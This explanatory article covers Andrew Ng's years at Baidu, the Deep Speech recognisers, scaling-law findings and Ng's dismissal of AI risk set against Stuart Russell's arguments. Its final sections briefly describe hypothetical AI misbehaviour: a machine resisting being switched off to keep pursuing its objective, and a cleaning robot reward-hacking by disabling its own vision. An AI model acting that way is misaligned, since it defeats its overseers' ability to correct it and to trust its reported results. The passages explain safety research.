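# Andrew Ng at Baidu, 2014–2017, and Ng's views on AI risk

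## What Ng ran at Baidu, and why Ng left

Andrew Ng, a London-born computer scientist, was chief scientist of Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, from May 2014 until spring 2017. He ran its research labs and, by the time he left, an artificial intelligence (AI) group of about 1,300 people. In the same years he became a prominent sceptic about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. He said that working now to stop AI from turning evil was like working on overpopulation on Mars.

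Ng grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore, studied at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Berkeley, and joined the Stanford faculty in 2002. He worked on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers to turn inputs into outputs by adjusting their internal numbers on examples. In 2011 he started a project inside Google, called Google Brain, to build far larger networks than a university could afford. Its most famous network had one billion connections and ran on 1,000 computers. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) recounts that the network learned to recognize cats and human faces from 10 million YouTube images, without labels showing which images contained them. Most of the deep learning that made money at the time was supervised learning, which trains on examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs in which a person has marked the cats.

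Ng was also a well-known teacher. More than 100,000 people enrolled in his 2011 online course on machine learning, according to the *Courses* page of his website. The next year he and Daphne Koller founded Coursera, a company that offers university courses online.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had founded the company with Eric Xu in 2000. In 2014, when it hired Ng, Baidu handled about 75 percent of desktop searches in China, down from 80 percent a year earlier.

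### The appointment of May 2014

Baidu announced Ng's hiring on 16 May 2014, at the opening of a research and development centre in Sunnyvale, California. The company put Ng in charge of three labs, collectively called Baidu Research (Baidu, 2014). The Silicon Valley AI Lab was new. The Beijing Deep Learning Lab was the existing Institute of Deep Learning, renamed, though people inside and outside the company kept using the old name. The Beijing Big Data Lab worked on large-scale data analysis.

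The $300 million figure made headlines. The San Jose Mercury News, in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014), described it as money to expand the Californian lab, with up to 200 employees. MIT Technology Review reported more precisely that the $300 million would be spent over five years on the lab and a development office on the same floor. Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers in the lab itself by the end of 2015. The money therefore covered more than research, and a good part of the building was for people who did other work.

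Adam Coates ran the Silicon Valley lab day to day. He had met Ng as a Stanford student in 2002, when Ng was working on remote-controlled helicopters like those Coates had built and flown in high school. The two had done research together ever since. In 2013 Coates led a Stanford team that used off-the-shelf graphics chips to roughly match the Google Brain network for about $20,000, a fiftieth of what Google's had cost. This approach mattered for Baidu's plans because training a speech recognition model could take a week or more, and Ng wanted to halve that time.

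Baidu's managers wanted foreign talent and a better reputation abroad. They hoped to earn half the company's revenue outside China by 2020, and they disliked that it was known for copying American products. An earlier attempt at a lab in California had not helped much. Yong Liu, who worked there briefly, told MIT Technology Review that all of the 30 or so senior engineers and scientists he found there were Chinese. Ng was open about his role in attracting recruits, and early hires such as Bryan Catanzaro, a researcher from the chip maker Nvidia, suggest that he succeeded.

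Ng wanted computing power and scale, and said he would choose projects that could "significantly influence" the lives of at least 100 million people. In an interview with Davis (2014), in *Baidu gets ex-Google scientist Ng in race for AI research*, he said the Beijing teams were already good at learning from labelled data. He said Sunnyvale would concentrate on unlabelled data, which he thought was closer to how humans and animals learn and more likely to produce a large breakthrough. However, the lab's best-known work, the speech recogniser Deep Speech, used supervised learning on a very large scale, training on recordings paired with transcripts.

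### From the labs to products

Baidu was using deep learning before Ng joined. Kai Yu, a friend who urged Ng to join, had opened the Beijing deep learning lab in 2012. Within four months Baidu was using the technique in voice search, where recognition errors fell by a quarter. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text from images by almost a third. Another of Yu's systems learned which qualities of an advertisement made people click on it, and Li told investors in April 2014, a month before Ng's appointment, that the technology had helped raise profits.

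Under Ng, deep learning spread well beyond those first uses, partly because an internal software platform let any Baidu engineer apply it without being a specialist. Ng told Carey (2016), in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*, that engineers had used the platform for things AI researchers like himself would never have thought of. His examples included programs that warned a day in advance that a hard disk in a data centre was about to fail, filtered spam and detected malware. Baidu's search also ran on deep learning. The speech work reached users more directly through SwiftScribe, an app Baidu built on Deep Speech to transcribe audio files.

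Ng's resignation post, reprinted in *Baidu AI Leader Andrew Ng Resigns* (Crowe, 2017), gives the fullest list of his team's results. Ng counted "many dozens" of AI projects supporting search, advertising, maps, take-out delivery, voice search, security and consumer finance. He also credited his team with starting two business units in two years, one for autonomous driving and one for DuerOS, a system for controlling devices by conversation. Smaller projects included turnstiles that open when they recognise a face and a medical chatbot named Melody. Ng wrote of "tremendous revenue and product impact", but he was describing his own work as he left, and the claim is hard to check from outside. Baidu's total revenue grew only 6 percent in 2016, after years of 35 to 55 percent growth, though a government crackdown on health advertising explains much of the slowdown.

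By March 2017 Ng's job had grown to leading an AI Group of roughly 1,300 people, including 300 in Baidu Research. They worked in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Sunnyvale, according to a Bloomberg report in IoT World Today's *Baidu Chief Scientist Ng to Depart in Setback for AI Push* (2017). Crowe's article mistakenly puts all 1,300 in the Silicon Valley AI Lab. Webb's *Baidu eyes second research space in US* reported that same week that the whole Sunnyvale site had about 200 people.

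Even among those 200, most did not report to Ng. After he resigned, a senior Baidu executive told MIT Technology Review that more than 60 percent of employees in the American labs, those working on autonomous driving, security and the advertising platform, had worked for somebody else. Outsiders most easily give Ng too much credit for driverless cars. He talked about them often and claimed the business unit as his team's creation, but Wang Jing, a senior vice president, managed it. South China Morning Post's *China’s Baidu names Lu Qi as head of new intelligent driving unit* reported that in early March 2017 Baidu folded that unit into a new Intelligent Driving Group under Qi Lu, the new chief operating officer. So Ng was directly responsible for research and for the central AI teams whose software other divisions used, while other executives ran the businesses that offered it to customers.

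### The ImageNet dispute of 2015

The worst public embarrassment of Ng's time at Baidu came from a small team in Baidu Research. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted 100,000 unfamiliar images into 1,000 categories. Teams could check their results on these images by submitting them to a server, whose page stated, "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

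On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that an unnamed group had got round the limit of two submissions a week by opening several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). Their fuller statement of 2 June identified the group as a team from Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015 the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

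The limit exists because a test stops being a reliable measure once a team can practise on it. If a team submits dozens of nearly identical programs, some will score slightly higher by luck, and reporting only the best score will make the team's work look better than it is. The organisers called this advantage "small but potentially significant", and added that a team could also use the test results to decide which methods to pursue next. A small advantage mattered here because the leading error rates were close. Baidu had reported 4.58 percent on 11 May, against 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). Baidu's lead over Google comes to about 220 images in 100,000.

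The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit again for 12 months. Press reports called this a ban. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for a "mistake". Baidu opened an inquiry, concluded that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit, and dismissed him. VentureBeat confirmed that the dismissed leader was Wu, who had come to Baidu in 2013, before Ng. Baidu also set up training sessions and a scientific advisory panel that engineers could consult.

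Wu denied cheating and told AIwire that the limit applied to each person. His paper had five authors, so he reckoned the team could have made about 260 submissions, well above the 200 it made. The wording of the rule leaves some room for this reading, but five people would need only five accounts, and the organisers counted at least 30. Wu also conceded that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week, which broke the rule even as he read it.

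It is less clear how far the affair reflects on Ng. Wu was a scientist at the Institute of Deep Learning, one of the three labs Ng led, but the team was five people working on computer hardware and systems. In a letter to Baidu staff that circulates as an unverified forum post, Ng purportedly wrote that the team's inexperience was partly to blame, because its members were systems engineers who had not understood why repeated testing matters, and no senior vision researcher had warned them. If the letter is genuine, Ng was admitting a failure of supervision as well as one man's misconduct.

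### The resignation of March 2017

Ng announced his departure late on Tuesday 21 March 2017, according to Axios' *AI expert Andrew Ng steps down from China's Baidu* (2017). His Medium post contained no complaint. He praised Li, Lu and his own successors by name, and explained the move by saying that AI's potential went far beyond technology companies and that the work "cannot be done by any single company". He told Bloomberg that he and Li had been discussing the departure for several months and that it was "all very amicable". He also said that he wanted to bring AI into health care and education, and that he would spend less time in China because his wife lived in the United States.

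Most of the coverage discussed Ng's departure alongside the arrival of Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive. On 16 January Baidu (2017) had named Lu president and chief operating officer, with authority over almost the whole business, from technology and products to marketing and sales. According to Lew (2017), Lu soon took over the driving unit and turned the voice-assistant team into a larger department. On 8 March, two weeks before Ng's announcement, Yuanqing Lin, director of the Institute of Deep Learning, became head of Baidu Research, the labs Ng had come to lead.

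Ng may have left because Lu's arrival reduced his role, or he and Li may have agreed on a handover before or around the time Lu came. The sequence of events fits both explanations equally well, but the "several months" of talks make a handover somewhat more likely. Other guesses were weaker. In the South China Morning Post's *Baidu’s chief scientist resigns, in a setback for company’s AI push*, an analyst at the research firm IDC said Ng probably saw a "golden opportunity" to become an entrepreneur. An unnamed source told the same newspaper that Beijing's air pollution was an unlikely cause, since Ng had spent about 60 percent of the previous year at the American labs.

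Accounts conflict on whether Baidu's shares fell before or after Ng announced his departure. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Plan for Artificial Intelligence without Andrew Ng* (2017) reported that they fell nearly 3 percent within hours of the news. The South China Morning Post reported that they fell 2.7 percent, to $171.40, before Ng published his post. The second version is more likely, because a post late on Tuesday would have come after American trading closed. In that case, the drop was not a reaction to his leaving. Analysts at Daiwa and Morningstar thought his absence could hurt Baidu. Some observers saw a wider problem with retaining staff, because Tong Zhang, who had led the Big Data Lab, had gone to Tencent, a rival, and Wang Jing was leaving to start a self-driving company.

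Wang Haifeng, a machine translation specialist who had joined Baidu in 2010, took over the AI Group. VentureBeat reported that Baidu merged its language, knowledge graph, deep learning and big data teams into the group and had Wang report to Lu. Lin headed Baidu Research for five months before another reshuffle removed him, according to *Head of Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning Lin Yuanqing Confirms Departure* (Dou, 2017). Wang took that job as well. Lu resigned in May 2018 after barely 18 months. He too cited family in the United States, and he denied press talk of infighting, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Executive Denies His Departure Due to Management Issues* (2018). Of the leaders Ng had praised by name in his farewell, only Wang rose, later becoming chief technology officer.

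In 2017 Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI online, and became chairman of Woebot, which makes a mental-health chatbot. In December he announced Landing.ai, a company meant to bring AI into factories, with the manufacturer Foxconn as its first partner, Quartz reported. He was also seeking $150 million for a venture fund. His more recent company, LearnVector, offers personalised tutoring and has raised $100 million, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

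The Silicon Valley AI Lab continued after Ng left. In the week he resigned, Baidu announced a second Californian site a mile from the first, with room for 150 people, and put Ya-Qin Zhang, the chairman of Baidu USA, in charge of both. Coates, the lab's other founder, was still directing it in August 2017. He had left by mid-September, as SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017) reported. When Baidu added labs for robotics and business intelligence in January 2018, Hersey (2018) still counted the Silicon Valley lab among the resulting five.

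## How Deep Speech worked and what it measured

Seven months after Ng's appointment, *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described the first version of the Silicon Valley AI Lab's speech recogniser. The paper has 11 authors, with Awni Hannun listed first and Ng last. A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) presented a much larger successor that also handled Mandarin. Ng is one of that paper's 34 authors, who are listed alphabetically.

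Most speech recognisers at the time were chains of parts that specialists built and tuned separately. One part converted the sound into features, which were measurements that experts had chosen. An acoustic model estimated which phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, best matched those features. A pronunciation dictionary listed each word's phonemes, and a language model, which scores how likely a string of words is, helped choose between candidate sentences. Deep learning had already improved these systems, but usually only their acoustic models. Engineers still had to rework the other parts by hand to make a recogniser work in a noisy room.

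End-to-end learning replaces most of that chain with one trained network. Deep Speech used no pronunciation dictionary or phonemes, and learned to map sound directly to letters. It was not entirely end-to-end, because it still relied on a separate language model to reach its best scores.

### One sentence through the network

To transcribe a spoken question such as "what is the weather like in Boston right now", one of the paper's examples, software cuts the recording into overlapping 20-millisecond windows and measures each window's power in each frequency band. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other.

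The spectrogram then passes through five hidden layers, which sit between the input and the output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero. The first layer takes in one window together with five to nine neighbours on each side, and the next two process each moment separately. The fourth layer is recurrent, meaning that its result at one moment feeds into its result at the next, which carries information along the sentence. Half of this layer runs forwards through the recording and the other half runs backwards, so later sounds can help identify earlier ones. The fifth layer combines the two directions. The network then gives a probability at each time step for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

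The team used a single recurrent layer and avoided the more elaborate memory units then popular, because simple layers ran faster on graphics chips. The system could process 2,300 hours of recordings in a few hours.

On its own the network tended to spell by ear, and in the weather question it wrote "bostin". No practical amount of recorded speech contains every name a user might say, but text is far more plentiful. The lab had up to 3 million recorded utterances, and trained its language model on 220 million phrases from the web. The system then searched for the text c that, given the audio x, had the highest value of

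Q(c) = log P(c|x) + α log P_lm(c) + β word_count(c)

The first term is the network's estimate of how well the letters fit the sound, and the second is the language model's estimate of how likely the words are. The third adds a bonus for each word, because a language model otherwise gives short sentences higher scores. The team set α and β by testing different values on separate recordings.

As an invented example, suppose the network gives the "bostin" version a probability of 0.5 and the "boston" version 0.3. In natural logarithms, "bostin" leads by about 0.5. If the language model assigns the "boston" sentence a probability a thousand times higher and α is 1, the second term favours "boston" by 6.9, so the search chooses it. Both versions have nine words, so β makes no difference. The same search turned "arther n tickets for the game" into "are there any tickets for the game".

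### Training without knowing where each letter falls

A transcript gives the words in a recording but not when each letter begins. Marking those times by hand would take far too long for thousands of hours of speech. Deep Speech avoided this work by training with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method other researchers had published in 2006.

Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains the method with the word "cat" spread over six time steps. Writing the blank as "_", the network might produce any of these:

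- c c a a a t
- c _ a a t _
- _ c a _ t t

Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the text, which is "cat" for all three lines. The blank also preserves double letters. Without a blank between its two l's, "hello" would become "helo".

CTC counts every such alignment as correct. Hannun's counting formula gives 84 of them for "cat" in six steps. CTC multiplies the probabilities of the six symbols in each alignment, then adds the 84 products. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so it is 4.6 when the alignments' combined probability is 0.01 and 0.7 when it is 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and no one has to specify which alignment to use.

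There are almost 10^40 possible alignments of 50 letters over 100 steps. The calculation is still fast because alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same step can share one running total.

Deep Speech needed a language model partly because CTC treats the symbol at each step as independent of the symbols at other steps, given the audio. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is "A", another "A" should be much more likely to follow, but CTC can't represent that.

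### Noise, and the results of 2014

The lab collected 5,000 hours of people reading aloud, from 9,600 speakers, and added public collections to reach more than 7,000 hours. Nearly all such recordings are made in quiet places. To prepare the system for noisy ones, the team added short noise clips from public videos to the clean speech. It used many different clips because a network could memorise a few hours of repeated noise and learn to subtract it. People also speak differently in noisy places, so the lab played loud noise through some readers' headphones while recording them.

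The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Writing "bostin" for "Boston" in the nine-word weather question gives an error rate of one in nine, or 11 percent.

Adding noise to the training data made the system more accurate on noisy speech without making it less accurate on clean speech. The team trained one network on 5,000 hours of the original recordings and another on the same recordings plus noise. On 100 noisy test utterances, the first network had an error rate of 28.7 percent and the second 22.6 percent. On 100 clean utterances, the rates were 9.2 and 9.0 percent.

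To compare Deep Speech with other laboratories' systems, the team tested it on Switchboard Hub5'00, a set of telephone conversations. Its error rate on the full set was 16.0 percent, against 18.4 percent for the best earlier published result. But the earlier system had trained on 300 hours of speech and Deep Speech on 2,300. When Deep Speech trained on only the 300 hours, its error rate was 25.9 percent, far worse than the earlier system's. A fairer comparison is with a conventional system trained on 2,000 hours, which had an error rate of 19.9 percent. End-to-end learning therefore did better than the conventional approach only with a lot of data. Several other groups had published results for only the easier part of the test, some as low as 10.4 percent, but those results don't establish how their systems would have done on the full set.

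Deep Speech's most striking result came on the lab's own noisy recordings, made in places such as a crowded cafeteria and a car in the rain. Its error rate was 19.1 percent, compared with 30.5 percent for Google's service, the best of four commercial systems. On clean speech the two were almost equal, at 6.56 percent for Deep Speech and 6.64 percent for Google.

The lab built this test itself with ten speakers, and scored only the utterances for which every system returned an answer (82 of the 100 noisy ones and 94 of the 100 clean ones). That rule probably helped the commercial services, since counting a missing answer as a complete failure would have made their scores much worse. It also probably removed some of the hardest recordings, which makes all the scores look better than they would in daily use. An 11-point lead is unlikely to be luck, but ten speakers are too few to show how large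 the lead would be among the public. Deep Speech also benefited from averaging six networks.

### Deep Speech 2

The 2015 system used the same basic method, but almost everything was bigger. The best English network had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and 100 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The lab trained it on 11,940 hours of English speech. Training on a single graphics chip would have taken three to six weeks. With 8 or 16 chips and custom software, it took three to five days, so researchers could try many more ideas.

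Part of the new data came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. An existing CTC network aligned the transcripts with the audio, software cut the recordings at silences, and a filter removed bad matches. For English, filtering lowered the transcripts' error rate from 17 to 5 percent and kept more than half of the material.

On a varied internal test, the error rate fell from 24.0 percent for the first system to 13.6 percent for the second. The team also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the public test sets. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team used the more accurate transcript. The table gives the word error rates, in percent, that Amodei and colleagues reported.

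| Test speech | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read news, 1992 set | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Read news, 1993 set | 6.94 | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, clearer set | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Commonwealth accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
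| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Noise test, quiet control | 6.30 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Noise test, real noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Noise test, simulated noise | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

Deep Speech 2 beat human crowd workers on three of the four sets of read speech. It did clearly worse than they did on three of the four accent groups and nearly matched them on Indian accents. On speech with real background noise, it made almost twice as many errors as they did. Crowd workers are an easier standard to beat than professional transcribers.

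For Mandarin, the network chose among about 6,000 characters, and the team did not need to build a pronunciation model or handle tones separately. On 100 short voice queries, the network got 3.7 percent of characters wrong, against 4.0 percent for five people working together. If the queries averaged ten characters, the difference was about three characters in the whole test. The network beat a single person more clearly on 250 queries, with 5.7 percent of characters wrong against 9.7 percent.

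The research system needed a whole utterance before it could transcribe any of it. A version for live use needed only a short stretch of audio beyond the point it was transcribing. On a Mandarin test, the live version had an error rate of 6.10 percent, compared with 5.81 percent for the research system.

In 2026, many recognisers pair a speech encoder, a network that turns sound into a form other software can use, with a large language model that writes the text. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026), however, describes one without a dedicated encoder. CTC is still used, for example in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026), where an encoder trained with it gives the language model draft transcripts.

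### What more data bought

The result that has stayed relevant longest is in a small table in the Deep Speech 2 paper. The team trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random samples of its English data and measured the word error rate each time.

| Hours of training speech | Error on regular speech (%) | Error on noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
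| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Amodei and colleagues reported that the error fell by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in data, and called the pattern a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. The figures fit that description only roughly. On regular speech, going from 120 to 1,200 hours of data cut the error by 53 percent, while going from 1,200 to 12,000 cut it by 39 percent. On noisy speech, the same two steps cut it by 55 and 41 percent.

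The network's fixed size may explain some of this, since a network can run out of capacity to use more data. In a separate comparison, larger networks did better, up to the largest the team tried. Either way, Baidu could expect to improve its recogniser by collecting more speech, even without a new method.

### From speech to scaling laws

Dario Amodei, whose name comes first on the paper only because the names are in alphabetical order, later became chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He came to Baidu in November 2014 from research in biology. Big Technology (2025) reports that the team was unsure how to judge his application until Greg Diamos, an early member, read his code and argued for hiring him.

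Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that his task had simply been to build the best speech recogniser possible, with plenty of data and graphics chips. He tried adding layers and data and training for longer, and saw "very consistent patterns". At first he assumed they held only for speech. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he had not measured things precisely at the time, and that the wider idea "clicked" in 2017, when he saw early results from GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model. Amodei was recalling this years later, but the 2015 tables confirm that the team had seen the pattern in speech.

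Amodei left after about a year, went to Google and joined OpenAI in 2016. Big Technology blames turf battles and interference from China for the break-up of the Baidu team, and says Ng declined to comment. But Diamos and Sharan Narang, another author of Deep Speech 2, were still at Baidu Research in December 2017, nine months after Ng resigned, when the lab published a much more thorough study of scaling.

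For that study, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years' worth of computing time on graphics chips. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, training networks on larger and larger samples and looking for the best network size at each step. In all four areas the error followed a power law over a wide range:

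error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α sets the height of the curve and β, a negative number, sets how steeply it falls. For speech β was −0.299, so ten times the data cut the rate of wrong characters by half. This is a larger drop than the 40 percent reported in 2015, but the studies are not directly comparable, because Hestness and colleagues counted wrong characters, left out the language model and let the network grow with the data. They also found that small networks stopped improving, with one of 1.7 million parameters levelling off at around 170 hours of speech and one of 6 million at around 860.

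More surprisingly, they found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. As the data grew, Deep Speech 2 and a quite different speech network improved at the same rate. A better design therefore reduced error by a fixed proportion, while more data kept reducing it until most of the remaining errors were ones that no model could remove. The gains from more data could be small. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, which means that halving their measure of error would take roughly 40,000 times as much text.

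Hestness and colleagues at Baidu cite a 2001 language study that had already found a similar pattern. Their own contribution was to show it across several fields at once. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) called the regularity "strikingly consistent", but objected that such studies gave no way to predict how well a particular model would perform. Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models in early 2020, and later that year found similar patterns for images, video and mathematics.

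In another interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*, February 2026), Amodei said he still held the view he wrote down in 2017, that computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever methods. He now also applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal. Ng had taken a different view while the Baidu results were coming in. He told Fortune in 2015 that researchers had not yet found the right ideas for learning without labelled answers.

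## The Mars comparison, step by step

Ng dismissed fears about dangerous AI partly because he thought researchers lacked the right ideas for learning without labels. Those fears were in the news in early 2015. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had talked about AI wiping out the human race, and the news site Fusion asked Ng what he thought. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces the interview, which had appeared by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) linked to it in a piece with the same title.

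Ng said he didn't work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might live there and be dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

Ng conceded that some AI might turn evil one day, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands". Over the next two years, he argued that there was no realistic path from present AI to evil AI, that intelligence is not the same as sentience, and that human-level AI would need very different algorithms and might be centuries away. He concluded that nobody could work productively on its dangers yet, and he considered job losses the more pressing problem.

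### How the wording changed

At the Structure Data conference in San Francisco in March 2016, Ng was now describing the fear as one of "killer robots" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In a Quora answer that year, he called it "AI evil superintelligence" (Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*). He used the phrase "evil AI killer robots" in a talk at Stanford, which was published ten days before he announced that he was leaving Baidu (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017, *Andrew Ng*).

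These phrases describe different dangers. "Evil" suggests malice. "Superintelligence" means ability far beyond a human's, whatever the motive. A killer robot could be a weapon that does what its owner wants. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) contrasts Ng's remark with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders urged the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Ng's remark is a poor answer to that letter, because an army can build such a weapon without human-level AI.

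In 2015 Ng used the comparison to explain how he spent his own time. A year later he applied it to anyone who worried, and in the Quora answer he wrote that fears of "evil killer AI" were causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He was milder at Structure Data, where he said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

Readers noticed the ambiguity early. In a 2015 discussion on the LessWrong forum titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter thought it was accurate for Ng to say he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Another replied that Ng had chosen an example that would be absurd to work on, and that this made the whole subject look ridiculous.

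### Evil, sentience and wrong goals

Ng based his claim that there was no path to evil AI on the commercial AI of the time, which was mostly supervised learning. He described this as mapping an input X to an output Y. In *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), he called it "such a narrow form of learning" that the hype about superintelligence was overblown. A speech recogniser, for example, only turns sound into text.

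He had made the point about sentience a few weeks before the Fusion interview. He told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that software was becoming more intelligent but that this "does not imply it is about to become sentient."

That is true, but an AI system can do harm without being sentient. Many researchers who worry about AI are concerned with misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described this concern in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that people give a machine a fixed objective but can't list everything they care about, so a capable enough machine may damage whatever they left out. It will also resist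 being switched off, even without a fear of death, because it can't reach its objective once it is off.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the program might fully understand the trouble and still disregard it, because nobody had made avoiding it part of the program's objective. He pointed out that a driver who gets better at driving does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

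I think Russell wins this exchange on sentience, but his argument has a large "if" in it.

It applies to a machine far more capable than people, and is little help in judging whether the software of 2015 was leading to one. That depended on what came after supervised learning. Reinforcement learning was one candidate, and Ng's Stanford group had already used it to make a helicopter fly upside down. The night before the Structure Data talk, a Google program had won at the board game Go with methods that went beyond supervised learning.

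### Translation and the missing algorithms

When Fusion asked whether AI might be sentient in 40 years, Ng spoke instead about human-level AI, which he said would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited translation between English and Chinese as evidence. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than any person could read, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in a very different way.

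The performance gap has since closed. *REBEAL* (2026), a November paper subtitled "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation", draws on yearly evaluations in which raters mark errors in translations. The references are human translations that the evaluations use as model answers. The comparison is less complete for Ng's example because the 2022 Chinese-to-English data include no ratings of the human reference.

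Ng was right that people learn from much less text than programs do, and this is still true. But he was wrong to infer that programs which learn so inefficiently could not catch up, because they did once they had enough data and computing power. He had good reason to expect this. He told Harris the same year that computing power and data drove much of the progress in machine learning, compared them to a rocket's engine and fuel, and noted that this opinion was unpopular in academia.

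New ideas also mattered. Language models use a network design from 2017 called the transformer, and they learn largely by predicting the next word of ordinary text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. This removed the shortage of labelled data that Ng had given as the main limit on deep learning. But next-word prediction is still a mapping from X to Y, so the change was smaller than the one he thought necessary.

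### How far off, and when to start

Ng's estimates of how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) is have become much shorter. In 2019 he told Stanford News that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away (*Stanford’s Robot Makers*). On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he said he expected humanity to reach AGI but found it hard to say whether it would take "100 years or 500 or 5000" (*Andrew Ng*). By February 2026 he was saying decades, according to PYMNTS (*AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*). In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a letter in his newsletter, he wrote "decades away or longer".

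An estimate that falls from centuries to decades in six years is a weak reason to put off preparing. Ng's definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires a system to do any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive. A system could be dangerous well before it met that standard. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, yet humans still decide whether chimpanzees survive.

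Russell's direct reply to the Mars remark is about how long preparation takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody would know how long a solution would take. Similarly, suppose that making AI safe takes 30 years. If dangerous AI is certain to be at least 100 years away, people can wait 70 years before starting. If it might arrive in 40 years, they can wait only ten.

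Russell's argument did not depend on AI being close. *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, quotes Russell's timeline of "say eighty years", which Russell called more conservative than the typical researcher's. That is close to the shortest figure Ng gave in 2020. The two men disagreed much more about when to begin preparing for AGI than about when it would arrive.

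Russell also thought the comparison misleading because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and universities spend heavily on making AI more capable. He proposed a different version, in which people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what they will breathe there. Overpopulation also builds up slowly, so colonists would have years to notice it and respond, but Ng gave no reason to expect as much warning with AI.

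The asteroid example also has a weakness. Astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate its path, but in 2015 nobody knew how a human-level AI would work. Ng could accept everything Russell says about preparation time and still ask what people should do to prepare.

### What researchers could do in 2016

An answer came three months after the Structure Data talk, partly from a former member of Ng's lab. Dario Amodei, who had worked on Deep Speech 2, was now at Google. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". They were interested in accidents, in which a system does something harmful that its designer did not intend, and used an office cleaning robot to illustrate them:

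- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers that it may throw out sweet wrappers but not phones.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
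- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office, and has to recognise that its methods may be dangerous in a factory.

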